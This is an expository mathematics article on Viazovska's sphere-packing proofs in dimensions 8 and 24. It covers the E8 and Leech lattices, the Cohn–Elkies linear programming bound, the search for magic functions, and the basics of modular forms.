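# Modular forms and magic functions in Viazovska's sphere-packing proofs

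## Sphere packing and the E8 and Leech lattices

The sphere packing problem asks for the largest fraction of n-dimensional space that equal balls can fill without overlapping. A ball is the set of all points within a fixed distance of its centre, so it is an interval on a line and a disc in the plane. Until 2016 mathematicians had an exact answer only in dimensions 1, 2 and 3. On 14 March of that year Maryna Viazovska posted a proof for dimension 8, and a week later she, Henry Cohn, Abhinav Kumar, Stephen D. Miller and Danylo Radchenko posted one for dimension 24. As of March 2026, these five dimensions were still the only ones with an exact answer (Khare 2026, *The Entrywise Calculus and Dimension-Free Positivity Preservers*).

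The two 2016 proofs use little geometry. They rest on a 2003 inequality by which any function with certain sign properties gives an upper bound on packing density. The hard part was finding a function whose bound equals the density of a known packing. Viazovska built one from modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions of a complex variable that come from number theory.

High-dimensional packings are also useful in communication. Suppose a transmitter sends a signal as a list of n numbers, which is a point in n-dimensional space, and noise moves that point by less than ε. The receiver can identify the original signal if the balls of radius ε around the permitted signals do not overlap. A denser packing therefore allows more signals at the same noise level.

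### Density, and the first three dimensions

Space is infinite, so "share of space" needs a limit. Viazovska (2017), in *The sphere packing problem in dimension 8*, works with balls of radius 1. Take a set of centres, any two of them at distance 2 or more, and let P be the union of the unit balls around them. Inside a large ball B(0, r) of radius r about the origin, P covers the fraction

Δ_P(r) = Vol(P ∩ B(0, r)) / Vol(B(0, r)).

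The density of P is the limit superior of this fraction as r grows, roughly the highest value it keeps returning to. The definition doesn't use an ordinary limit because, for some packings, that limit does not exist. In *Modular Magic*, Slipper (2018) gives the example of a regular grid of balls from which every ball whose distance from the origin lies between (2k)! and (2k+1)! for some k has been deleted. As r grows, the covered fraction keeps rising and falling without converging.

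The sphere packing constant Δ_n is the supremum of the densities of all packings in dimension n. Groemer proved that some packing attains Δ_n, and that the fraction of a large ball covered by this packing converges to Δ_n as the ball grows, wherever the ball is centred (recounted in Cohn 2016, *A Conceptual Breakthrough in Sphere Packing*). Such a packing is never unique, because removing a single ball leaves the density unchanged.

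In dimension 1, intervals tile the line, so Δ_1 = 1. In the plane, discs in a square grid cover π/4 ≈ 0.785 of the area. The honeycomb arrangement, where each disc touches six others, covers π/√12 ≈ 0.9069. Lagrange's work of 1773 showed that no other regular grid does better. Axel Thue offered a proof for arbitrary arrangements. De Laat and Vallentin (2016) date it to 1892 in *A Breakthrough in Sphere Packing*, while Khare dates it to 1910. Some experts considered Thue's proof incomplete, and László Fejes Tóth gave the first fully rigorous one in 1940.

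Dimension 3 took much longer. Johannes Kepler conjectured in 1611 that the way grocers stack oranges, with density π/√18 ≈ 0.7405, is the best possible. Gauss proved this for regular grids in 1831. In 1953 Fejes Tóth showed that the general case could be reduced to a finite but enormous computation, and in 1998 Thomas Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson completed such a computation. Their proof runs to more than 300 pages and depends on about 100,000 optimization problems solved by computer. Hales and a large team later verified every step with proof-checking software. The problem is hard partly because the best packing is far from unique. Each new honeycomb layer can sit in either of two sets of hollows in the layer below, so uncountably many stackings have the same density.

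A natural way to extend this kind of argument to dimension 8 is to divide space into cells around the balls and bound how full each cell can be. However, the number of possible cell shapes, and of ways they can fit together, grows too large for a person or a computer to sort through. A ball can touch at most 12 others of its size in three dimensions, but 240 in eight and 196,560 in twenty-four. In *The work of Maryna Viazovska*, Cohn (2022) reports that nobody has found a workable approach to such a proof, though he leaves open that one exists.

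Intuition from low dimensions also fails in higher ones. Stacking the best layers from the dimension below gives an optimal packing in dimensions 2 and 3, but by dimension 10 it gives a packing less dense than the best known. The best known packing in dimension 10 is not a lattice packing, and it is more than 8 percent denser than the best known lattice packing.

The exact value in dimension 24 is unusual, since for large n mathematicians know only rough bounds on the best density. If a packing has no room for another ball, doubling every radius must cover all of space, because any uncovered point could have been the centre of a new ball. Doubling the radius multiplies volume by 2ⁿ, so the original packing had density at least 2⁻ⁿ. Kabatiansky and Levenshtein proved in 1978 that the density is at most about 2^(−0.599n). *Sphere Packings in Higher Dimension (after Boaz Klartag)* (Aubrun, 2026)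 describes a much better lower bound, but an exponential gap remains between it and the best upper bound. The 1978 exponent stood until August 2026, when OpenAI announced that its model Astra had improved it, as Murtagh reported in *OpenAI cracks the hidden math that keeps your texts from turning to gibberish*.

### Lattices and periodic packings

The "regular grids" above are lattices. A lattice Λ in n-dimensional space is the set of all integer combinations m₁v₁ + … + mₙvₙ of n linearly independent vectors. These vectors span a parallelepiped whose translates by the vectors of Λ tile space. Its volume, written vol(Λ), is |det(v₁, …, vₙ)| and does not depend on the choice of basis.

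A ball at every lattice point means one ball per tile. The largest radius r that avoids overlap is half the length of the shortest non-zero vector. Since a ball of radius r has volume π^(n/2) rⁿ/(n/2)! when n is even, the density of the packing is

π^(n/2) rⁿ / ((n/2)! · vol(Λ)).

More generally, the centres of a periodic packing form N shifted copies of one lattice, and its density is N times the expression above. Nobody knows whether every dimension has a periodic packing of density Δ_n, but periodic packings always come arbitrarily close. Slipper's proof takes a large cube of side 2r in which the given packing nearly reaches its overall density, removes the balls that cross the cube's walls, and fills space with copies of what remains. The removed balls lie in a region near the walls that makes up at most 4n/r of the cube's volume, a fraction that tends to zero as r grows. An upper bound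 that holds for every periodic packing therefore holds for every packing.

Each lattice Λ has a dual lattice Λ*, the set of all vectors y such that the inner product x·y is an integer for every x in Λ. A coarse lattice has a fine dual. For example, the dual of the multiples of 2 on the line is the set of multiples of 1/2. In general, vol(Λ*) = 1/vol(Λ).

The E8 and Leech lattices are both even and unimodular. A lattice Λ is even if the squared length |x|² of each of its vectors is an even integer. It is unimodular if all inner products between its vectors are integers and vol(Λ) = 1. Evenness already implies that the inner products are integers, because 2x·y = |x+y|² − |x|² − |y|² is then even. Every even lattice is therefore contained in its dual. If the lattice is also unimodular, it equals its dual, because both have volume 1 and a lattice properly contained in another has larger volume.

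Such lattices exist only when n is a multiple of 8. De Laat and Vallentin, who count rotated copies as the same lattice, list one in dimension 8, two in dimension 16, 24 in dimension 24, and more than a billion in dimension 32.

### The E8 lattice

E8 is the only even unimodular lattice in dimension 8. Korkine and Zolotareff constructed it in 1873 using quadratic forms. The clearest way to construct it starts from the checkerboard lattice D_n, the set of integer vectors whose coordinates add up to an even number. In three dimensions, this lattice gives the usual way of stacking oranges. The shortest non-zero vectors of D_n, such as (1, 1, 0, …, 0), have length √2 in every dimension.

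D_n has holes, points far from all lattice points, and the deep ones look like (½, ½, …, ½). The distance from this point to the nearest lattice points is √(n/4), which grows with n while the spacing of the lattice stays at √2. In high dimensions the holes are therefore cavernous and D_n wastes a great deal of space. At n = 8, as Cohn points out, the distance is √(8/4) = √2, exactly the spacing of the lattice. A ball of the same size fits into the hole with nothing to spare. Filling this hole and all its copies under shifts by D8 gives

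E8 = D8 ∪ (D8 + (½, …, ½)).

In coordinates, E8 consists of the vectors whose eight entries are either all integers or all halves of odd integers, with an even sum in both cases.

E8 is a lattice because two vectors from the shifted copy add up to a vector of D8, since twice the shift vector is (1, …, 1), whose entries add up to 8. It is also even, meaning that every squared length is an even integer. For y in D8, |y|² is even because an integer and its square have the same parity and the entries of y have an even sum. For a vector in the shifted copy, |y + (½, …, ½)|² = |y|² + (y₁ + … + y₈) + 2, which is a sum of three even numbers. The shortest non-zero vectors therefore have length √2, and (1, 1, 0, …, 0) is one of them.

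The density now takes three steps.

1. The integer lattice has tiles of volume 1. D8 keeps every second point of it, so vol(D8) = 2. Adding a shifted copy doubles the number of points again, so vol(E8) = 1.
2. The shortest vectors have length √2, so the balls have radius r = √2/2, and r⁸ = 1/16.
3. A ball of this radius has volume (π⁴/4!) · (1/16) = π⁴/384, and dividing by vol(E8) = 1 leaves the density at π⁴/384 ≈ 0.25367.

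The E8 packing fills about a quarter of eight-dimensional space. This is 16 times as much as balls centred on the integer lattice can fill, since their radius can be at most ½. Blichfeldt proved in 1935 that no lattice in dimension 8 gives a denser packing than E8. Whether a non-lattice packing could be denser remained open until 2016.

### The Leech lattice

John Leech found the 24-dimensional counterpart of E8, the Leech lattice, in the 1960s. Of its more than twenty constructions, de Laat and Vallentin give one that starts from the binary Golay code, an error-correcting code from 1949. The code is a set of 2¹² = 4,096 strings of 24 zeros and ones, closed under addition modulo 2, in which every nonzero string contains 8, 12, 16 or 24 ones.

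The construction starts with the lattice L of all vectors y/√2, where y is an integer vector whose pattern of odd and even entries is a string of the code. Without the condition on the pattern, the tiles would have volume 2⁻¹². The code allows one in every 2¹² patterns, so vol(L) = 1. L is even and unimodular, but it gives a disappointing packing because it contains vectors such as (2, 0, …, 0)/√2, whose length is only √2.

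The repair resembles the step from the integer lattice to E8, which replaces half of the points with a shifted half. The entries of y always have an even sum. The vectors for which this sum is a multiple of 4 stay in place, and the others are shifted by (1, …, 1)/√8. Together, the two halves form the Leech lattice Λ24, which is again even with vol(Λ24) = 1.

The change leaves no vectors of length √2. In the unshifted half, such a vector would need |y|² = 4, so the non-zero entries of y would be either a single ±2 or four ±1s. The condition on the sum rules out the first case, and the code rules out the second because none of its strings has exactly four ones. In the shifted half, every coordinate is an odd multiple of 1/√8, so the squared length is at least 24/8 = 3 and, being even, at least 4. The shortest non-zero vectors of Λ24 therefore have length 2.

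The Leech lattice Λ24 packs balls of radius 1, one per cell of volume 1, so its density is the volume of the unit ball, π¹²/12! ≈ 0.00193. That is 2²⁴ (nearly 17 million) times the density of the integer lattice packing in the same dimension. It also slightly exceeds the best known density in dimension 23, although record densities otherwise fall steadily as the dimension increases over this range. Conway showed in 1969 that Λ24 is the only even unimodular lattice in dimension 24 without vectors of length √2. In 2004 Cohn and Kumar proved, with computer help, that no lattice in that dimension packs more densely.

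Both lattices are even, so every vector length has the form √(2k) for a whole number k. Nonzero lengths occur for every k ≥ 1 in E8 and every k ≥ 2 in the Leech lattice. Both lattices are famous for their enormous symmetry groups, but Slipper remarks that the optimality proofs make little use of such exceptional features. The proofs need the list of lengths, the tile volume of 1 and the self-duality.

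### The Fourier transform and z → −1/z

The proofs study a lattice by adding up the values of a function over its points. The Fourier transform of a function f on n-dimensional space is

f̂(y) = ∫ f(x) e^(−2πi x·y) dx,

which measures how strongly the wave with frequency vector y is present in f. Applying the transform twice gives f(−x). For a radial function, one whose value depends only on the distance |x| from the origin, this is f itself. If the transform merely multiplies a non-zero radial function by a constant c, then c² = 1, so c must be 1 or −1. Such a function is a Fourier eigenfunction.

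All the functions here are Schwartz functions, which means that they are smooth and that they and all their derivatives decay faster than any inverse power of |x|. The Fourier transform of a Schwartz function is also a Schwartz function, and every sum and integral below converges.

Poisson summation connects the transform with lattices. For a Schwartz function f and a lattice Λ,

Σ f(x) over x in Λ = (1/vol(Λ)) · Σ f̂(y) over y in Λ*.

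The proof of the Poisson summation formula uses the function F(v) = Σ f(x + v), summed over x in Λ. Shifting v by a lattice vector only reorders the sum, so F is periodic with respect to Λ and has a Fourier series. The waves e^(2πi y·v) with the same periodicity are those with y in Λ*, and the coefficient of each is f̂(y)/vol(Λ). Setting v = 0 gives the formula. For E8 and the Leech lattice, Λ* = Λ and vol(Λ) = 1, so f and f̂ have the same sum over the lattice.

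The last ingredient is the Gaussian. The function e^(−π|x|²) is its own Fourier transform. Stretching or squeezing it gives the rule that, for t > 0, the transform of e^(−πt|x|²) is t^(−n/2) e^(−π|y|²/t). Both sides still make sense, and still agree, when t is a complex number with positive real part. Writing t = −iz moves z into the upper half-plane, the set of complex numbers with positive imaginary part, and the rule becomes

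e^(πi|x|²z) → (i/z)^(n/2) e^(πi|y|²(−1/z)).

When n is a multiple of 8, as it is in both proofs, i^(n/2) = 1, so the Fourier transform of the complex Gaussian with parameter z is z^(−n/2) times the one with parameter −1/z. In other even dimensions, a power of i remains in the factor.

Take n = 8 and z = 2i. The function is the narrow Gaussian e^(−2π|x|²). Since −1/(2i) = i/2 and (2i)⁻⁴ = 1/16, its transform is the wide and low Gaussian (1/16) e^(−π|y|²/2). A second transform takes the wide one back to the narrow one. Their sum,

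e^(−2π|x|²) + (1/16) e^(−π|x|²/2),

therefore does not change at all under the Fourier transform, and their difference changes only its sign. This is a recipe for eigenfunctions: combine Gaussians for many values of z, with weights that are suitably balanced under z → −1/z. Viazovska's functions are continuous versions of this sum, with an integral over z in place of two terms.

Summing the Gaussian e^(πi|x|²z) over all points x of E8 gives the lattice's theta series, which shows where suitable weights might come from. By Poisson summation, the theta series at z equals z⁻⁴ times its value at −1/z. Replacing z by z + 1 leaves every term unchanged because |x|² is always even. The theta series therefore obeys a fixed rule under both z → z + 1 and z → −1/z, the two substitutions used to define a modular form.

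## The linear programming bound of 2003 and the missing function

Linear programming maximizes or minimizes a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. Philippe Delsarte brought it into coding theory in 1972, and *Sphere Packing and Quantum Gravity* (2019) traces later bounds on sphere packings back to that work. His method is easiest to follow for a finite set C of points on the unit sphere in n-dimensional space, any two of them separated by at least some fixed angle. For each n there are polynomials P₀ = 1, P₁, P₂, … for which the sum of P_j(x·y) over all ordered pairs of points in C, including each point paired with itself, is never negative. Suppose f = a₀P₀ + a₁P₁ + …, with a₀ > 0 and all other a_j ≥ 0, is zero or negative at every inner product that two distinct points of C could have. Pairs of distinct points then add nothing positive to the sum of f(x·y) over all pairs, so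 that sum is at most |C|·f(1), where |C| is the number of points. The sum is also at least a₀|C|², the contribution of P₀ alone. Hence |C| ≤ f(1)/a₀.

In 1979 Levenshtein, and independently Odlyzko and Sloane, used this method to find how many balls can touch a given ball of the same size. Their polynomials gave upper bounds of exactly 240 in dimension 8 and 196,560 in dimension 24, which E8 and the Leech lattice attain. In most other dimensions the method gives a bound that is not a whole number.

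Kabatiansky and Levenshtein derived their 1978 sphere-packing bound indirectly, by first using linear programming to bound sets of points on a sphere. In 2003, Cohn and Elkies applied linear programming directly to Euclidean space in *New upper bounds on sphere packings I*. D. V. Gorbachev independently found essentially the same theorem. Cohn and Zhao proved in *Sphere packing bounds via spherical codes* (2012) that the direct bound is at least as strong as the indirect one in every dimension.

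### The theorem and its proof

Let f be a real-valued Schwartz function on n-dimensional space and r a positive number, such that

1. f(0) = f̂(0) > 0,
2. f(x) ≤ 0 whenever |x| ≥ r,
3. f̂(y) ≥ 0 for every y.

Then no packing in dimension n has density greater than the volume of a ball of radius r/2.

A smaller r gives a better bound. If f(0) and f̂(0) are positive but different, the theorem still holds with an extra factor f(0)/f̂(0) in the bound. Stretching f changes r and this factor in ways that cancel, as *Dual Linear Programming Bounds for Sphere Packing via Discrete Reductions* (2022) points out, so we can fix whichever is convenient. The bound is called the "linear programming bound" because the conditions are linear in f, although the program has infinitely many unknowns and constraints.

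For a lattice packing the proof takes a few lines. Rescale the lattice Λ so that its shortest non-zero vectors have length r. The balls then have radius r/2 and the density is vol(B_{r/2})/vol(Λ), where B_{r/2} is a ball of that radius, so it suffices to show that vol(Λ) ≥ 1. Poisson summation gives the equality in the middle of

f(0) ≥ Σ f(x) over x in Λ = (1/vol(Λ)) · Σ f̂(y) over y in Λ* ≥ f̂(0)/vol(Λ).

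The left inequality holds because every non-zero x in Λ has length at least r, and f is zero or negative at those lengths. The right one holds because f̂ is never negative, so dropping every term except y = 0 cannot increase the sum. Since f(0) = f̂(0) > 0, comparing the two ends of the chain gives vol(Λ) ≥ 1.

A periodic packing has centres t_j + x, where x runs over Λ and t₁, …, t_N are the N shifts. Its density is N·vol(B_{r/2})/vol(Λ), so the goal becomes vol(Λ) ≥ N. The proof of Poisson summation also yields a shifted version,

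Σ f(x + v) over x in Λ = (1/vol(Λ)) · Σ f̂(y) e^(2πi y·v) over y in Λ*.

Put v = t_j − t_k and add up the results for all N² choices of j and k. On the right, f̂(y) picks up the factor Σ e^(2πi y·(t_j − t_k)), summed over j and k. This double sum is the product of the number Σ_j e^(2πi y·t_j) and its complex conjugate, so it equals a squared absolute value:

Σ_{j,k} Σ_x f(t_j − t_k + x) = (1/vol(Λ)) · Σ_y f̂(y) · |Σ_j e^(2πi y·t_j)|².

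On the left, t_j − t_k + x is the difference between two centres. Its length is at least r unless the centres coincide, which happens only for j = k and x = 0. The left side is therefore at most N·f(0). No term on the right is negative, and the y = 0 term equals N²·f̂(0)/vol(Λ). So N·f(0) ≥ N²·f̂(0)/vol(Λ), which gives vol(Λ) ≥ N. The squared sum serves the same purpose here as the polynomials P_j do for points on a sphere.

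Proving the bound for periodic packings proves it for all packings, because periodic ones come arbitrarily close to the best density. Cohn (2002) gave another proof of the theorem, using theta series, in *New upper bounds on sphere packings II*.

The argument starts from an exact identity between two infinite sums and discards all but the terms at the origin. This looks wasteful, but Cohn remarks that there is little choice, since the other terms depend on an unknown lattice. In a few dimensions, the discarded terms can all be zero.

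### One dimension in full

On the line, take f(x) = max(1 − |x|, 0), a tent of height 1 over the interval from −1 to 1. It equals the length of the overlap between two unit intervals whose centres lie a distance |x| apart. In other words, f is the convolution with itself of the function u that is 1 on [−½, ½] and 0 elsewhere. The transform of u is

∫ e^(−2πixy) dx from −½ to ½ = sin(πy)/(πy),

and the Fourier transform turns convolutions into products, so

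f̂(y) = (sin(πy)/(πy))².

The Fourier transform of f is a square, so it is never negative, and at y = 0 it equals 1, the same as f(0). Since f(x) = 0 for |x| ≥ 1, the conditions hold with r = 1. The theorem then bounds the density by 1, the length of an interval of radius ½.

The tent has corners, so it is not a Schwartz function, but Cohn and Elkies prove their theorem for a wider class. They only require |f(x)| and |f̂(x)| to be bounded by a constant times (1 + |x|)^(−n−δ) for some δ > 0, and the tent satisfies this with n = 1 and δ = 1.

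The result is obvious, since intervals cannot cover more than the whole line, but the example shows how the bound can be exact. The best packing has its centres at the integers. The tent function is zero at every non-zero integer, and so is its transform, because sin(πk) = 0. Poisson summation over the integers therefore reduces to 1 = 1, and the terms that the proof discards are all zero.

The same construction works in higher dimensions with the overlap of two balls of radius ½, but the bound it gives there is trivial. If V is the volume of such a ball, then f(0) = V and f̂(0) = V², so the upper bound on the packing density is V·(V/V²) = 1, which every packing satisfies.

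Cohn and Elkies give a second optimal function for the line, which they found from its roots:

f(x) = (1/(1 − x²)) · (sin(πx)/(πx))².

The squared factor has a double root at every non-zero integer, and dividing by 1 − x² leaves single roots at 1 and −1. So f is positive for |x| < 1 and changes sign only at 1 and −1. Its transform is positive inside the interval from −1 to 1 and vanishes outside it.

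### Bounds that nearly match

The theorem gives no method for finding a good f. However, if f satisfies the conditions, so does the average of all its rotated copies, with the same r. We can therefore take f to be radial and write f(s) for its value at distance s from the origin. This reduces the search to functions of a single variable, but it has proved harder than that suggests.

A polynomial in |x|² times the Gaussian e^(−π|x|²) is convenient for computer work because its Fourier transform is another polynomial times the same Gaussian. The Gaussian is always positive, so only the signs of the two polynomials matter, and a computer can check these rigorously. Cohn and Elkies required f and f̂ to have double roots at certain radii, which gives linear equations for the polynomial's coefficients. They then adjusted the radii gradually by computer until r stopped shrinking.

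The linear programming bound gave the best upper bounds then known in every dimension from 4 to 36, but in most of them it was still far above the density of the best known packing. To match E8 in dimension 8, the theorem needs r = √2, since a ball of radius √2/2 has volume π⁴/384, which is the density of E8. To match the Leech lattice in dimension 24, it needs r = 2. With eleven forced double roots, Cohn and Elkies reached r² ≈ 2.0000005 in dimension 8, which gives a bound only 1.000001 times the density of E8. In dimension 24, their bound was 1.0007071 times the density of the Leech lattice.

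Cohn and Kumar pushed the computation much further in *Optimality and uniqueness of the Leech lattice among lattices* (2004). Their function for dimension 24 uses a polynomial of degree 803 and shows that no packing is more than 1 + 1.65 × 10⁻³⁰ times as dense as the Leech lattice. They checked all its properties in exact arithmetic. Cohn and Miller went further still in *Some properties of optimal functions for sphere packing* (2016), but they used floating-point calculations that they did not turn into a formal proof.

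| Upper bound | Multiple of E8 density | Multiple of Leech density |
|---|---|---|
| Rogers, the best before 2003 | 1.01216 | 1.27241 |
| 2003 | 1.000001 | 1.0007071 |
| 2004 | 1 + 10⁻¹⁴ | 1 + 1.65 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| March 2016, floating point | 1 + 6.32 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 1 + 7.28 × 10⁻⁵¹ |

The 2004 figure is so much better for the Leech lattice because Cohn and Kumar needed that accuracy for another proof and spent more computer time on it.

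In 2003 Cohn and Elkies conjectured that some function makes the bound exact in dimensions 2, 8 and 24. Such a function came to be called a "magic function". Numerical evidence made the conjecture very hard to doubt but did not prove it. Cohn notes that the bound might in principle have agreed with the true density to a hundred decimal places and then differed from it. Any proof had to use something special about these dimensions, because in dimension 16 the same computation gives r² ≈ 3.025 rather than exactly 3.

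### What a magic function for E8 must look like

Suppose that f satisfies the conditions of the theorem in dimension 8 with r = √2, and scale it so that f(0) = f̂(0) = 1. Since E8 is its own dual and has volume 1, the chain of inequalities in the proof becomes

1 = f(0) ≥ Σ f(x) = Σ f̂(x) ≥ f̂(0) = 1,

with both sums over E8. Its two ends are equal, so nothing can be lost in between. On the left, the discarded terms are all zero or negative and add up to zero, so each of them is zero. On the right they are all zero or positive, and again each must be zero. Both f and f̂ therefore vanish at every non-zero point of E8. For radial functions this means

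f(√(2k)) = f̂(√(2k)) = 0 for k = 1, 2, 3, …

By the sign conditions, f̂ is never negative, so it cannot change sign at a root, and each of its roots must be at least double. Beyond √2, f is never positive, so its roots at 2, √6, √8 and so on must also be at least double. At √2, f may change from positive to negative, so that root can be simple.

In fact it must cross there with a definite slope, which Cohn and Miller derive by a neat trick. For s close to 1, apply Poisson summation to the stretched function f(sx), whose transform is s⁻⁸ f̂(y/s):

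Σ f(sx) = s⁻⁸ · Σ f̂(y/s).

Differentiating both sides with respect to s and setting s = 1 turns the left side into Σ |x| f′(|x|). The slope of f is zero at its double roots, so only the 240 shortest vectors contribute, and they give 240 · √2 · f′(√2). On the right, f̂ and its slope are both zero at the double roots of f̂, which leaves only −8 · f̂(0) = −8. Therefore f′(√2) = −√2/60 ≈ −0.024. Since this slope isn't zero, √2 is a single root of f.

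The Leech lattice gives the same pattern starting at length 2: a single root of f at 2, double roots of f at √6, √8, √10, …, and double roots of f̂ at all of these lengths, including 2. Conversely, in both cases, if a radial Schwartz function f and its transform have exactly these roots, Poisson summation gives f(0) = f̂(0), and all the sign conditions hold after multiplying f by −1 if necessary.

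Cohn and Elkies had already shown that if the magic function f has no other roots, E8 is the only periodic packing of maximal density. Any periodic packing as dense as E8 can be scaled to have one centre per unit volume and shifted to put a centre at the origin. Equality in the bound must hold for this packing too, so every distance between two centres is a root of f and has the form √(2k). The inner products between centres are then integers, for the same reason as in an even lattice, so the centres generate an even lattice. The square of such a lattice's volume is a positive integer, so the lattice has at most one point per unit volume. The packing already has that many, so it must be the whole lattice, and the lattice must be unimodular. E8 is the only even unimodular lattice in dimension 8.

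Cohn and Kumar used an approximate form of this reasoning years before anyone had the exact function. They took an arbitrary 24-dimensional lattice of volume 1 at least as dense as the Leech lattice. With their nearly magic f, Poisson summation shows that any negative terms must be very small. No lattice vector can therefore have a length at which f is appreciably negative, so every nonzero vector has length very close to 2, √6 or √8, or at least about √10. They then showed that exactly 196,560 vectors have length close to 2, and that these are arranged almost exactly as in the Leech lattice. Since the Leech lattice was already known to be denser than every other lattice sufficiently close to it, the arbitrary lattice had to be the Leech lattice. This argument works only for lattices, and for general packings a nearly magic function gives only a nearly sharp bound.

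### Two sets of roots at once

Knowing every root of a function often amounts to knowing the function, and on the line it did. The trouble in dimension 8 is that the roots belong to two functions, f and f̂, and each determines the other. Placing roots in one of them is easy. For example,

f(x) = sin²(π|x|²/2) · e^(−π|x|²)

has a double root at every √(2k). Writing the squared sine in terms of complex exponentials turns f into a sum of three complex Gaussians, and the rule for transforming Gaussians in dimension 8 gives

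f̂(y) = ½ e^(−π|y|²) + ⅛ e^(−π|y|²/2) cos(π|y|²/2).

At |y| = √(2k) the cosine is 1 or −1, so f̂ has none of the desired roots, and it is even negative at √2, √6, √10 and so on. Changing f to fix f̂ would spoil the roots of f. Cohn attributes this difficulty to the phenomenon behind Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, that one cannot freely choose a function and also control its transform.

Imitating the one-dimensional solution also fails. Replacing its sine with a Bessel function, the natural counterpart in n dimensions, reproduces a bound that Levenshtein found in 1979, which is not sharp in any dimension above 1. Cohn and Elkies explained why no function f of this type would work. Its transform f̂ is zero outside some ball, so f can have only about a constant times R roots up to distance R. A magic function for E8 needs roots at √2, √4, √6, …, roughly R²/2 of them up to distance R, so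 its transform cannot be zero outside a ball. Cohn and Elkies also tried to write f as an infinite product over its roots, but the products were intractable.

Cohn and Miller prescribed the roots systematically. They took f to be a polynomial times a Gaussian and forced f and f̂ to have the right roots at the first k vector lengths. Together with f(0) = 1, this gives 4k linear equations for 4k coefficients, and they proved that the solution always exists and is unique. The hope was that these functions would converge to the magic function as k grew. In dimension 8 the resulting bound improved until about k = 40, where it was within one part in a million of the density of E8, and then got worse. It was 1.557 times that density at k = 120 and 0.916 times at k = 130. A true upper bound cannot be lower than the density of E8, so the function must have developed an unwanted change of sign. In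 dimension 24 the computed bound was negative by k = 60. Cohn and Miller compare this to Runge's phenomenon, in which a polynomial forced through too many evenly spaced points swings wildly between them.

Cohn and Miller fixed the problem by keeping the first two-thirds of the roots at the true lengths and pushing the others outwards by increasing amounts, until the square of the last one was 25 percent too large. The functions then stabilized quickly, and k = 600 gave the figures for March 2016 in the table. The constants two-thirds and 25 percent were more or less arbitrary, and nobody could prove that the functions converge.

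By then mathematicians could treat the magic functions as known for practical purposes, computing them to dozens of digits and looking for patterns. The most striking pattern was in their behaviour near the origin. In dimension 24, Cohn and Miller's numerical coefficient of |x|² for f begins −2.627655677655677655677…, and the repeating block of digits suggests that the coefficient is rational. They conjectured that, with f(0) = f̂(0) = 1, the series for f and f̂ begin as follows.

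| Dimension | f(x) | f̂(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 − (27/10)\|x\|² + … | 1 − (3/2)\|x\|² + … |
| 24 | 1 − (14347/5460)\|x\|² + … | 1 − (205/156)\|x\|² + … |

The coefficient of |x|⁴ for f in dimension 8 is 4.21675012…, and neither it nor its counterparts matched any familiar number. If these and all the later coefficients had been recognizable too, the series would have defined the function. Cohn and Miller also found that the integral of f(s)s³ over all s > 0 in dimension 8 appears to be exactly 1/15, but they could not identify the corresponding integral in dimension 24.

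Another of their conjectures keeps the roots at the E8 lengths but changes the dimension n in which one takes the Fourier transform. For 0 < n < 10 the ratio f(0)/f̂(0) then seems to equal

−(n⁴ − 56n³ + 1184n² − 11200n + 40320) / (16(n − 10)(n − 14)(n − 18)).

At n = 8 the fraction is 1920/1920 = 1, as required. For other n the function has no known meaning for packings, but the formula suggested that its existence might not depend on special properties of eight dimensions.

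With single roots instead of double ones, the problem sometimes has a simple answer. In dimension 8, Cohn and Miller found that the function

sin(π|x|²/2) · (|x|² − 4/(π√3)) · e^(−√3π|x|²/2)

only changes sign under the Fourier transform. It is therefore a Fourier eigenfunction with a root at every √(2k), and so is its transform. Unfortunately it changes sign at each of those roots, which makes it useless for the packing bound. They knew no comparable formula with double roots.

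There were reasons to suspect that modular forms would supply the missing function. In an interview with de Laat and Vallentin, Miller said that the rational coefficients were related to Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that appears throughout the theory of modular forms, and called this a strong hint. Over the years, many people had suggested using modular forms. Cohn told the same interviewers that he had once tried a Laplace transform of a modular form, which is a mixture of infinitely many Gaussians weighted by the modular form. He saw no way to get the roots even roughly right and dropped the idea. Cohn and Miller's paper, which contains conjectures about the function but no formula for it, is dated 15 March 2016, one day after Viazovska posted hers.

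## Modular forms and quasimodular forms

A modular form is a function on the upper half-plane with one symmetry under z → z + 1 and another under z → −1/z. The theta series of E8 is an example. Very few functions have both symmetries, so a handful of coefficients is enough to identify one.

### Two substitutions and a weight

Both substitutions map the upper half-plane to itself. Adding 1 slides it sideways, while z → −1/z fixes the point i and exchanges points near 0 with points high up. Combining the two in all possible ways gives exactly the maps

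z → (az + b)/(cz + d), with integers a, b, c, d and ad − bc = 1,

which form the modular group.

These maps can bring any point z into the region where |z| ≥ 1 and the real part lies between −½ and ½. Shifting z by a whole number brings its real part into this range. If |z| < 1 after the shift, replacing z by −1/z increases the imaginary part from Im z to Im z/|z|². We then repeat both steps as needed. The process ends because the maps can give z only finitely many imaginary parts greater than its original one.

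A modular form of weight k is a holomorphic function f (one with a complex derivative at every point) that stays bounded as the imaginary part of z grows and satisfies

f(z + 1) = f(z) and f(−1/z) = zᵏ f(z).

The values of f in the region above therefore determine it everywhere. Hariharan (2025), in *Viazovska's Magic Function in Dimension 8*, describes the weight as the amount of correction f needs after a substitution. Only even weights matter here, because using the second rule twice brings z back to itself and gives f(z) = (−1)ᵏ f(z), so f must be zero when k is odd.

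Since f has period 1, it has a Fourier series

f(z) = a₀ + a₁q + a₂q² + …, where q = e^(2πiz).

The q-series of f is f(z) = Σ aₙqⁿ, where q = e^(2πiz). As z moves up the half-plane, q tends to 0 and negative powers of q grow without bound, so if f stays bounded there, its q-series has no negative powers. If a₀, …, a_(m−1) are zero and a_m is not, f has a zero of order m at q = 0.

### Why a few coefficients are enough

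A non-zero modular form f of weight k has k/12 zeros in the region above, counted with multiplicity. This count includes any zero at q = 0 and counts matching boundary points once. A zero at i counts only ½ and a zero at the corner (−1 + i√3)/2 only ⅓, because some substitutions fix these points. Zagier proves this in *Elliptic Modular Forms and Their Applications* by integrating f′/f around the boundary of the region, which counts the zeros inside. The integrals along the two vertical sides cancel because f has period 1. On the arc at the bottom, z → −1/z maps the left half onto the right half, and the factor zᵏ leaves a contribution of k/12.

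Suppose the coefficient of qⁿ in f is zero whenever 0 ≤ n ≤ k/12. Then f has a zero at q = 0 of order greater than k/12. A non-zero form of weight k cannot have that many zeros, so f = 0. Two forms of weight k that agree in these coefficients are therefore equal, because their difference is zero. Since at most k/12 + 1 coefficients determine each form, the space of forms of weight k has dimension at most k/12 + 1. Sphere Packing in Lean's *Modular forms*, part of the plan for a computer-checked version of Viazovska's proof, gets the same result by a different method.

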